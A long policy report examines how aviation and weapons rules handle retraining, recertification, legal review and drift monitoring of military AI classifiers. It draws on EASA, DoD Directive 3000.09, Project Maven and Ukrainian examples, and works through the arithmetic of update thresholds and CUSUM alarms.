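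The 2025 notice covers safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. For early uses, the Military Aviation Authority recommends models that "remain fixed" within defined operating conditions, and warns that systems that adapt in use would be significantly challenging to certify. The applicant proposes how to justify the AI in a certified aircraft and seeks the authority's agreement through a document called a Military Certification Review Item. Where AI replaces an existing method, the applicant may be able to argue that the AI performs at least as well.

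The authority also expects continued monitoring for evidence against the safety case, which would have been useful on the Nimrod. It does not provide a procedure for replacing one fixed model with the next, so a developer with quarterly updates would have to agree on a procedure with the regulator.

In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes learned AI, meaning frozen models, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The air force replaces the invented fleet's classifier 120 times in 30 years, but the classifier still counts as learned AI because no version changes while it is flying. The distinction helps a regulator decide which systems to consider first, but not how much of the evidence for version 56 an air force can reuse for version 57.

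EASA has gone furthest into that question. Its concept paper contains a table of what developers must redo when they reuse an approved model, and the kinds of change closely follow DO-178C's provisions for previously developed software. Counting the entries gives a rough measure of how much evidence each change reopens:

| Change to an approved model | New data needed? | Training objectives reopened, of 15 | Implementation objectives reopened, of 11 |
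|---|---|---|---|
| New place of use, such as another airport | Yes | 12 | 10 |
| New function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | 15 | 11 |
| New version of the training software | No | 15 | 11 |
| New processor | No | 0 | 11 |

Changing the processor looks fairly manageable by these counts, which leave out a few final checks that developers must always repeat. Developers keep the evidence about data and training, but have to rerun the test set on the new hardware and recheck how the model performs with noisy inputs and in adverse conditions.

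None of the rows describes ordinary retraining, in which developers train a model on newer data for the same job. DO-178C's provisions begin with the modification of existing software. In the corresponding place, EASA has only a preliminary note that modifying previously developed models "is not warranted". The note could mean that developers should not modify an approved model, or that such changes need no separate guidance.

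The section on transfer learning comes closer because it covers retraining a model on additional data for a new or adapted task. Nearly all the objectives for data, training and implementation apply again in that case. If EASA treated a routine quarterly update the same way, the developers of the invented classifier would have to assemble an almost complete set of evidence every three months. They could automate much of the testing, but somebody would still have to review the results.

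The concept paper is guidance, not yet a rule. The agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a proposed third issue of the paper in June 2026, as EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. The new issue extends the guidance to more automated systems and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August. A further proposal, which would apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

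### The unfinished industry standard

Developers are also waiting for a standard that SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, have been developing jointly since 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It is meant to work alongside DO-178C and to do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software.

The committee has had difficulty finishing the standard. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

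The first issue, once published, will cover only part of what air forces want to fly. The August 2025 draft covers only supervised learning with models that do not adapt in service, leaves out information security and human factors, and may not be used for anything above Level C. A vehicle classifier could fit within these limits, but an agent that steers a fighter probably could not, because a flight control failure can destroy the aircraft. Developers also often train such agents by reinforcement learning, which the committee has put off to a second issue.

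De Cacqueray and colleagues tried an earlier stage of the process, from requirements to a verified model, on their two military examples and found it could be applied to both. But they raise two concerns. First, secrecy may prevent a customer from telling the developer where and how it will use a system, so the developer may define the wrong operating conditions and collect the wrong images. Second, enemies will introduce new decoys and jammers, and each response could mean retraining the model and recertifying it, more often than in civil aviation. De Cacqueray and colleagues think the standard may need adjusting to allow this.

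### An object detector at Level D

Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, worked through a case close to the invented fleet. Their system, Air Sight, is meant for reconnaissance aircraft and detects military and civilian vehicles in camera images. They built it by training YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection network, on a public dataset of military vehicle images.

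No authority certified Air Sight. The researchers, at a university in Hyderabad, assessed it against a scheme of their own, which adds checks on data, models and users to DO-178C's processes for Level D. They assumed that the conventional parts of the system could be certified in the usual way. They then scored the development work, the testing, the quality assurance and the configuration management out of 100, partly by hand and partly with automated checks, and combined the scores:

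0.30 × 78.2 + 0.35 × 90.0 + 0.20 × 52.5 + 0.15 × 61.5 ≈ 74.7

A score from 70 to 80 means "Moderate Assurance" on their scale, and they concluded that Air Sight met the criteria for Level D. The lowest scores were 55 for monitoring after certification and 58 for managing changes, the activities that matter most over a long service life.

A weighted average can hide weaknesses like these. Monitoring makes up 35 per cent of the quality-assurance score, which makes up 20 per cent of the total. If Air Sight had no monitoring and its score for it dropped from 55 to zero, the total would fall by only about 3.9 points (55 × 0.35 × 0.20), to about 70.8, and the system would keep its grade. Under DO-178C, by contrast, a developer cannot make up for a missed objective by doing well on another.

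The researchers also tested the model on images with added random noise. About 79 per cent of its detections were correct, and it found 75 per cent of the objects. They describe the loss of performance as minimal but do not print the figures for clean images next to these. The Level D rating does not establish whether missing a quarter of the vehicles is acceptable, which depends on what the crew does with the labels.

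Sridhar and colleagues say Air Sight would need recertification if its accuracy fell below the required level, if the distribution of the data or the model's architecture changed by more than 30 per cent, if its missions or operating conditions underwent a major change, or if the way it handles uncertain cases changed. Otherwise, they expect periodic checks for drift to be enough for a typical service life.

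The list does not include retraining. Developers could keep the architecture, add a few thousand recent images to the training data and replace every weight without reaching the 30 per cent limit. The scheme does call for version control, documentation and review of significant updates, with "a potential recertification", but the researchers acknowledge that Air Sight had no structured process for updates after approval. They also do not justify the 30 per cent figure. A new type of truck that made up 5 per cent of traffic might barely shift the overall distribution, even if the model misidentified every one.

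Their expectation that full recertification will seldom be necessary is hard to reconcile with the Airbus engineers' prediction of frequent updates. The Airbus view seems more plausible for a military system. Air Sight's own monitoring had already found label drift, which the researchers attributed to vehicles and conditions missing from the original data.

Both teams gave vehicle recognition a low rating. Sridhar and colleagues chose Level D. De Cacqueray and colleagues put their target-recognition system at Level E, for which DO-178C has no objectives, but recommended following the new process anyway to make the system more available and effective. The ratings are correct under airworthiness rules, which cover only safe flight. By the same reasoning, an engineer could classify retraining a target-recognition model as a minor change, no matter how many objects the model labeled differently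 afterwards.

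## When do the rules require a changed model to be tested, approved or legally reviewed again?

Rules on weapons cover some of the mistakes that airworthiness rules leave out, such as wrong labels from a target-recognition model. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be tested again after any change. Many of these weapons never need approval from senior officials, and the rest need it again only if a changed version differs "substantially" from the one approved. Lawyers must also review modified weapons, but neither the directive nor the relevant treaty settles whether retraining a model counts as a modification.

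### Which weapons the American directive covers

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track, identify and prioritise targets, as long as the operator makes the final choice.

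If the aircraft in the invented fleet were armed, the classifier would be part of a semi-autonomous system, because crews check its labels and choose the targets. An armed drone that used the same model to find military vehicles in a given area and attacked them without human approval would be autonomous. This would be true even if an operator had restricted it to one type of tank, because the directive counts a system as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects individual targets or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks.

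Some learned components fall outside the directive. It does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not govern a Navy drone that only looks for mines. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, and people disagree about what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured a smaller update but also saw the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a serious gap.

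### Tests after a change

New weapons go through initial operational tests, in which military users try them in realistic conditions. Section 3 of the Department of Defense directive covers what happens afterwards, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike:

- Any further change must undergo appropriate verification and testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.
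- Testers must use the best methods available to the Pentagon, automate them where feasible, and look for new operating states.
- Each new or revised operating state needs extra tests of how the system behaves in it.
- A change to the state transition matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more tests.

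An operating state is a description of what the system is doing, and the state transition matrix sets out which states can follow which. For the invented drone, a simple version might look like this:

| From | To searching | To tracking | To attacking | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
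| Returning | No | No | No | Yes |

The drone has to track a vehicle before it can attack. If programmers let it go straight from searching to attacking, one entry would change from "No" to "Yes", and the whole drone might need new operational tests.

Retraining the model changes none of these yes-or-no entries. The drone still searches, tracks, attacks and returns in the same order, but it may start tracking buses. Engineers could instead fill the matrix with probabilities, such as the chance that the drone starts tracking when a bus is in view. The matrix would then change if retraining raised that chance from 1 to 3 per cent. The directive's definition refers to a system's "ability" to move between states, which fits yes-or-no entries better but does not exclude probabilities. Routine retraining would never trigger the clause on whole-system tests if the entries were yes-or-no, but could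 trigger it every quarter if they were probabilities.

The requirement to test any change applies in either case, but the directive does not define the "critical safety features" that these tests protect. A limit that keeps the drone inside its assigned area is clearly such a feature, but it is less clear whether the model's accuracy is. If a test team checked only the area limit and the abort command, a retrained model that attacked more buses could pass. A broader reading that includes accuracy seems more faithful to the text, because the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels. How much testing is "appropriate" is a matter for the Pentagon's test manual and guidebook.

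The directive also requires fast retraining. Testers must confirm that a weapon's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Officials who approve an autonomous weapon for use must verify that its developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive sets no similar speed requirement for the tests that follow reprogramming.

### When senior officials have to approve again

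An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. Three top officials make each decision: the Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and either the research chief (before development) or the acquisition chief (before fielding). Before fielding, they must verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that somebody is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use, which amounts to a check for drift.

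The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging equipment and not people
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

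A Patriot battery defending an air base in an automatic mode would probably be exempt if an operator could stop it. The invented fleet's classifier would probably be exempt too, because it belongs to a semi-autonomous system. All 120 versions could therefore enter service without the three officials seeing any of them.

The armed drone would need the senior review. A later version would need it again, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon and fall outside the scope of the approval. The table shows how these rules would apply to some possible changes.

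| Change to the drone | Tests under Section 3? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch to a maintenance menu | Yes, probably brief | No |
| Retraining on newer images of the same targets | Yes | Only if the algorithms "substantially differ" |
| Retraining to attack boats as well as vehicles | Yes | Probably, unless the approval already covered boats |
| Same weights, new region | If monitoring shows a need | Unclear, because nobody has modified the drone |

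In the last case, commanders also have a duty to use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. This could bar them from using it in the new region until it has been tested more there.

The directive provides no way to measure "substantially". An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only if the service that owns the weapon asks. The directive requires officials to document a decision that a weapon is exempt, but not a decision that an update is too small to matter.

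Many small updates can therefore add up unnoticed. Suppose that each quarterly update changes the label, "military" or "civilian", on a random 1 per cent of a set of stored images. Some labels will later change back. After n updates, the share of images whose label differs from the one the approved version gave is:

(1 − 0.98ⁿ) / 2

The model would differ from the approved version on 1 per cent of images after one update, nearly 6 per cent after six, and about 17 per cent after twenty, or five years. If the service regarded a 5 per cent difference as substantial, each update would fall well below the limit, but the sixth would take the total past it. Real updates do not change labels at random, and many of the changes would be corrections. Even so, after five years the model in use would label about one image in six differently from the one the officials approved.

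The wording guards against this if people apply it carefully, because a new version is to be compared with the approved weapon rather than with last quarter's version. A test team can easily make that comparison by keeping the approved weights and running them on the same images as each new release.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the tests in Section 3, so a weapon rushed into service still needs testing after each change.

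Outsiders cannot find out how officials have interpreted "substantially". A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The revision that Trump ordered

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and requires yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to the rules.

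NSPM-11 describes the new version only in general terms. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing, but does not mention the exemptions or the threshold for a new senior review. Another of its orders may matter more for recertification. It gave defence and intelligence leaders until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI, including methods for the "sustainment" of high-security systems after they enter service. These methods could provide the missing measure of a substantial change, although parts may stay classified.

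The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a rule would prevent a supplier from quietly retraining a fielded model. But the memorandum does not define "materially" either, and it does not specify what tests should come before approval.

Yearly reviews of the directive would complicate recertification. The hypothetical drone would be in service for about thirty of them between 2030 and 2060. If one review widened the definition of an autonomous weapon, some exempt weapons might need senior approval even though nobody had changed them. NSPM-11 does not specify what happens to weapons approved under older rules.

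### Faster fielding and a smaller test office

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already pushed for speed in the January 2026 memorandum, which set a 30-day target for fielding new frontier models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quoted his view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" in *The NDAA*, a commentary on defence legislation. The memorandum's waiver board cannot set aside statutes, but Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy. As written, the memorandum might therefore let the board waive the tests required after a change, which still apply under the directive's own waiver.

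Patches to the conventional software around a model may also come faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported on guidance for "Accelerated Mission Software" that took effect on 8 September 2026.

Much of the retesting depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who sets the standards for testing changes and directs the extra tests for new operating states. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the director's staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, and ended the office's contractor support, arguing that it had been doing redundant work. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

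A 46-person office that oversees major weapons programmes could hardly examine every quarterly update to every model. It would have to rely on tests run by the programmes themselves, whose managers are under pressure to field new versions quickly.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has so far demanded information about the directive without making its tests or approvals law. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps in the yearly defence authorisation acts:

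- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- The act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of each waiver within 30 days.

The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires a waiver notice to give the reasons, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The duty also applies to any successor of Directive 3000.09, so replacing the directive would not end it. But the Pentagon does not have to notify Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing this gap, since a waiver for an urgent need could otherwise last for years. On a platform with a thirty-year life, an emergency exception could become the normal basis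 for using a weapon.

None of these provisions requires the Pentagon to report an ordinary update. If a service decides that an updated model does not differ substantially from the approved version, the service does not have to obtain a waiver or give notice.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year within the department. A specialised component that only a few crews use could fall below that number even if its mistakes could kill people.

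Bills for fiscal 2027 would go further. The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and would require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write testing criteria and the directive's review process into law. The Arms Control Association reported that it would also make the chief tester's office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration wants to shrink that office's budget.

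Two parts of the Senate draft would help with long service lives. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The American Patriot batteries in 1991 kept no such records. With such records, a test team could rerun old decisions on each new version of a model and see which ones changed.

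Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October 2026, but the Senate version had only cleared committee. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate draft does not address the directive's waiver. They suggest that any detailed rules expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them, so that the law does not become outdated. The Center for American Progress also urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

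### Britain's duties through life

Britain's main rules on military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. They are broader than the American directive because they cover all of the ministry's AI, including unarmed systems such as mine-hunting drones. Teams remain responsible for an AI system throughout its life, and the main parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

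This approach suits a component that changes every quarter, because the duty applies whether or not anyone classifies an update as substantial. It also leaves a lot to each team's judgement. On British aircraft, developers must satisfy the Military Aviation Authority as well.

### Does retraining create a weapon that lawyers must review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

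The treaty does not define "new". The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews recommends reviewing an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, and also reviewing a weapon that passed an earlier review and was then modified. If only a change of function triggers a review, retraining a classifier on newer pictures of the same trucks would probably not require one, while training it to recognise boats probably would. If any modification after an earlier review is enough, both would. The guide does not bind states, and it was not written for components that developers retrain every few months.

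The Department of Defense directive calls for legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and doesn't limit this to substantial modifications. Read literally, it might require a legal review for each of the 120 versions of the invented fleet's classifier, even though the classifier never needs a senior review. A service could make this manageable by having a lawyer confirm in a short note that an update stays within the limits of the last full review.

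Whether such a note is enough depends on what the full review relied on. Lawyers who review a rifle mostly examine what its bullets do to a body, and a software update will not change that. The laws of war also prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. For a drone that chooses its own targets, meeting this rule depends largely on how well the model distinguishes tanks from buses. Retraining changes the evidence of how well it does this, which is the main argument for a new review.

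There is a reasonable case against legally reviewing every version. A slightly higher error rate does not make a lawful weapon indiscriminate, and commanders still have to judge each attack by the circumstances. Lawyers would also have little time for difficult cases if they had to examine hundreds of routine updates. The first review could instead set limits for later versions. For example, lawyers might find the drone lawful provided that its model mistakes no more than one in 200 civilian vehicles for military ones. Engineers could then check each version against that limit and return to the lawyers if a version failed or the targets changed.

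It is hard to tell what states do in practice because only a small minority are publicly known to have a standing procedure for reviewing weapons, and those states rarely publish results. In the United States, the 2026 act added legal reviews to the subjects the Pentagon must cover in its yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the text in AGORA.

Talks at the United Nations have not settled when a changed model must be reviewed again, either. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus. The guiding principles they endorsed in 2019 repeat the duty to review new weapons but do not mention retraining. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. A growing number of states want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous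 weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### Is it worth retesting every change?

Supporters of fast updates point out that keeping the old model in service also carries risks. If an enemy introduces a decoy that fools the model, the weapon will keep attacking decoys or missing real launchers while the update is tested. The Airbus engineers who studied military uses of the new aviation standard expected this problem to come up often. An air force that takes six months to approve each version loses much of the benefit of a component that can learn within days.

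In a letter to Hegseth that June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes to the directive would affect American forces. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. After such an incident, a host country might withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace, and Gallego thought this gave enemies a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

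The Patriot failure at Dhahran partly supports both positions. The corrected software arrived a day too late, so delay did harm. But if Skeel's account is right, the timing error became dangerous because programmers had made an earlier improvement in only some of the places that needed it, and better testing of that update might have revealed the mistake.

Whether to install a replacement model before testing it depends on how its expected error compares with the current model's. As a rough example, suppose a new decoy makes the current model mislabel 10 per cent of vehicles, and testing its replacement takes a month. The replacement fixes this problem but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would make it mislabel 30 per cent of vehicles, so the expected error from that fault is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 per cent. Since this is far below 10 per cent, the air force would do better to install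 the replacement at once and test it while it is in use. If the decoy made the current model mislabel only 1 per cent of vehicles, waiting for the tests would be safer.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, although attacking a bus full of civilians is much worse than missing a truck. It also assumes that the air force knows how often its updates contain hidden faults. The air force could estimate this rate only by thoroughly testing many earlier updates and recording the results. A service that skips tests to save time therefore loses the evidence it needs to judge when skipping them is safe.

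## Is a frozen model safe to leave alone?

A model approved on tests from a particular time and place can become unreliable as soon as it moves to a new region, even if its weights never change. Freezing the model does let an air force avoid faulty updates and much of the work of recertification, because the approved weights would still be in the aircraft thirty years later.

### The case for freezing

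When a model is frozen, crews use the same version the testers examined. If an aircraft misidentifies a bus in 2041, investigators can run the recorded image through the same weights on the same kind of processor and get the same label. If the model were updated quarterly, investigators would first have to work out which version the aircraft carried.

A frozen model also builds up more evidence from service. In the hypothetical fleet, it would have 300,000 flight hours after five years, while a version replaced every quarter would have at most 15,000. Crews would have had time to learn which of the frozen model's labels to distrust, and retraining could not introduce new errors.

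On some tasks, a frozen model's performance declines little over time. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models to sort scientific papers by subject. Most scored about 98 out of 100, and only about three points lower on papers from later years. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) examined forecasts of computer workloads and found no gradual decline in accuracy across all 16 data series. On one machine, the errors rose sharply, then fell again when the workload returned to its earlier pattern.

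A model that helps a tanker locate the aircraft it is refuelling may also lose accuracy slowly, since the tanker refuels the same few aircraft types for years. Accuracy will probably fall faster in a model that classifies vehicles on a battlefield.

### How an approval lapses while the weights stay the same

Holzinger and Colletti distinguish three kinds of drift. If x is an image and y is its correct label, they are:

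- **Changed inputs, P(x).** The images look different, but each vehicle keeps its correct label. A new camera, a scratched lens, snow or a first deployment over jungle can cause this.
- **Changed meaning, P(y | x).** The same image now needs a different label. This happens when an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, or carries ammunition in ordinary civilian vans.
- **A changed mix, P(y).** Some kinds of vehicle become more or less common.

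Training on new images can often correct for changed inputs. A change in what the inputs mean is harder to fix, because some of the old training labels are now wrong. If a van full of ammunition looks exactly like a van full of bread, retraining can't enable a model to distinguish them from camera images.

A change in the mix of military and civilian vehicles can make a model's labels much less trustworthy even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier labels 95 per cent of military vehicles and 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. On a road where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles are military, it correctly flags 190 and wrongly flags 8, so 96 per cent of its "military" labels are right. If only 10 in 1,000 are military, it correctly flags 9.5 on average and wrongly flags 9.9, so about half of those labels are wrong. A crew that learned to trust the label on the first road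 would be badly misled on the second.

Enemies can also cause drift on purpose. Camouflage and decoys usually change the model's inputs, as snow does, but an enemy can try several disguises and keep the one that works. Freezing the model makes this easier, because a disguise that fools one aircraft will probably fool every other aircraft with the same weights.

### How much accuracy models lose

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how new terrain affects a network that identifies 40 types of civilian vehicle in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works through cloud and at night. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It correctly identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in new images of those scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Guessing would have achieved 2.5 per cent.

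The network had partly learned to recognise the ground. Shaya trained another version on images with the vehicles blanked out, and it still identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6 per cent of the time in the training scenes, but only 6.9 per cent in the new scenes. A version given only the vehicles reached 30.8 per cent in the new scenes, so removing the background recovered a small part of the loss.

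This test was harsh because 29 of the 40 vehicle types appeared in only one of the two training scenes. A weapons programme would probably collect more varied images. But an authority that tested the network only on the training scenes would have seen a score of nearly 97 per cent and no sign of a problem.

Flying at a different height can also cause errors, because it changes the angle at which the radar looks down. In a separate experiment, Shaya's networks scored 83 to 89 per cent at the single angle each was trained on. They averaged 57 per cent when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39 per cent when it differed by 30 and 26 per cent when it differed by 45.

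New cameras cause similar problems. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested models that find drones in thermal video. In one test, a model trained on one camera system and tested on another had a detection score of 0.459, compared with 0.690 for a model trained and tested on the same system. Even without a new camera, automatic contrast adjustment could make a model suddenly stop detecting a drone.

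Battlefield video also varies a great deal. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It classified 81 per cent correctly in the first video, 45 per cent in the second and 88 per cent in the third. They attributed the differences to video quality. An average over all three would have hidden the low accuracy on the second.

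Most evidence on how models age over decades comes from civilian data. Holzinger and Colletti used 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 and trained models to label each sitter as male or female. Two of the most accurate models scored about 93 per cent on the period they had trained on and 79 per cent on later years. A much simpler model scored 69 per cent on its training period and 7 points lower on later years. The accurate models relied on details that changed with fashion, and every model's accuracy was close to chance when the gap between training and test periods was longest.

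These rates do not carry over to a vehicle classifier, since trucks do not change the way hairstyles do. The ranking may still matter to an authority choosing a model to freeze for ten years, because the model with the best test score could also lose accuracy fastest.

### Project Maven in the jungle and the snow

The best public record of military recognition models in new surroundings comes from Project Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images. Most of what is known comes from interviews by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about the project. She reports figures for "accuracy" or "success rates", but there is no published test method for them.

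Early versions of Maven's models performed poorly even in the places they were meant for. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia in 2017 were wrong. The models improved, but mostly for dry, dusty terrain. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle.

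The same thing happened in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that the models could not recognise objects in snow or tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans gathered satellite images of the Russian tanks heading for Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said some of this retraining happened overnight.

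But recovery took longer than a night. The invasion began in late February, and Kraus writes that by May American troops were frequently passing Maven's findings to Ukraine. The army also had to collect and label images, and training one model could take 10,000 of them.

These results are old, but in tests reported in early 2024 Maven still identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the wider system as dramatically better since then, but gives no recognition rates. The older failures are still useful because they show how quickly drift can occur. Maven's models lost most of their value as soon as they were used in a new country.

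### How fast recognition software ages in Ukraine

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes a Ukrainian team that trained models on footage from roadside cameras to track Russian columns. The models became less useful when the Russians retreated from the north and vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads. Within months of the invasion, the team had to start again with drone footage, which showed vehicles from different angles and at different sizes.

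The clearest public figure for how long an update takes comes from Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to record enough training examples, then updates all the stations remotely. Zvook mainly alerts air defences and signals to radar crews when to switch on, so a faulty update would do less direct harm than one in a weapon that chooses targets.

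An enemy can repaint a truck in an afternoon, which may make it harder for a camera-based model to recognise. In June 2026, RFE/RL reported that Russian forces were painting zebra stripes on military vehicles, apparently to confuse the AI in Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, said developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a model, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Pictures of a truck with black-and-white swirls had already appeared. Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, said it was adapting continuously but would not discuss specifics, so there is no public figure for how often it updates its models to compare with Zvook's week.

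Ukraine has at least made the data easier to get. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* describes a secure platform that gives developers millions of labelled frames from drone flights, which few countries could match in peacetime.

Developers could instead try to build a frozen model that tolerates unusual paint. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, warned RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. A model that tolerates more disguises may also label more civilian vehicles as military. Humphreys noted that people easily recognise a striped truck, so an air force that leaves a model unchanged has good reason to keep a crew member checking its labels.

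### Monitoring without the right answers

Directive 3000.09 requires someone to monitor an autonomous weapon's operating environment for changes but doesn't specify a method. An air force rarely knows during a flight whether the model has labeled a vehicle correctly, but it can measure the brightness of the images, the share of vehicles that receive each label, how often the model's confidence is low, and how often its labels differ from those of the crew or another sensor.

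Slow changes are easy to miss in such figures. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for tracking shifts in data, warns that gradual decline may go unnoticed until somebody revises the model, and recommends alarms based on trends. One long-established method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become too large to dismiss as chance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

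Here xₜ is the day's measurement, μ is its normal value, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it. When S exceeds a threshold h, the system raises an alarm.

Suppose that in the approval tests the invented classifier was unsure about 5 per cent of vehicles. The air force sets μ = 5, k = 1 and h = 5, and on day 4 one aircraft starts to meet trucks with new camouflage:

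| Flying day | Unsure labels (%) | Change before the zero limit | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | +3 | 6 (alarm) |

On its own, day 5 looks no worse than day 2. The alarm sounds on day 6 because three high readings came in a row.
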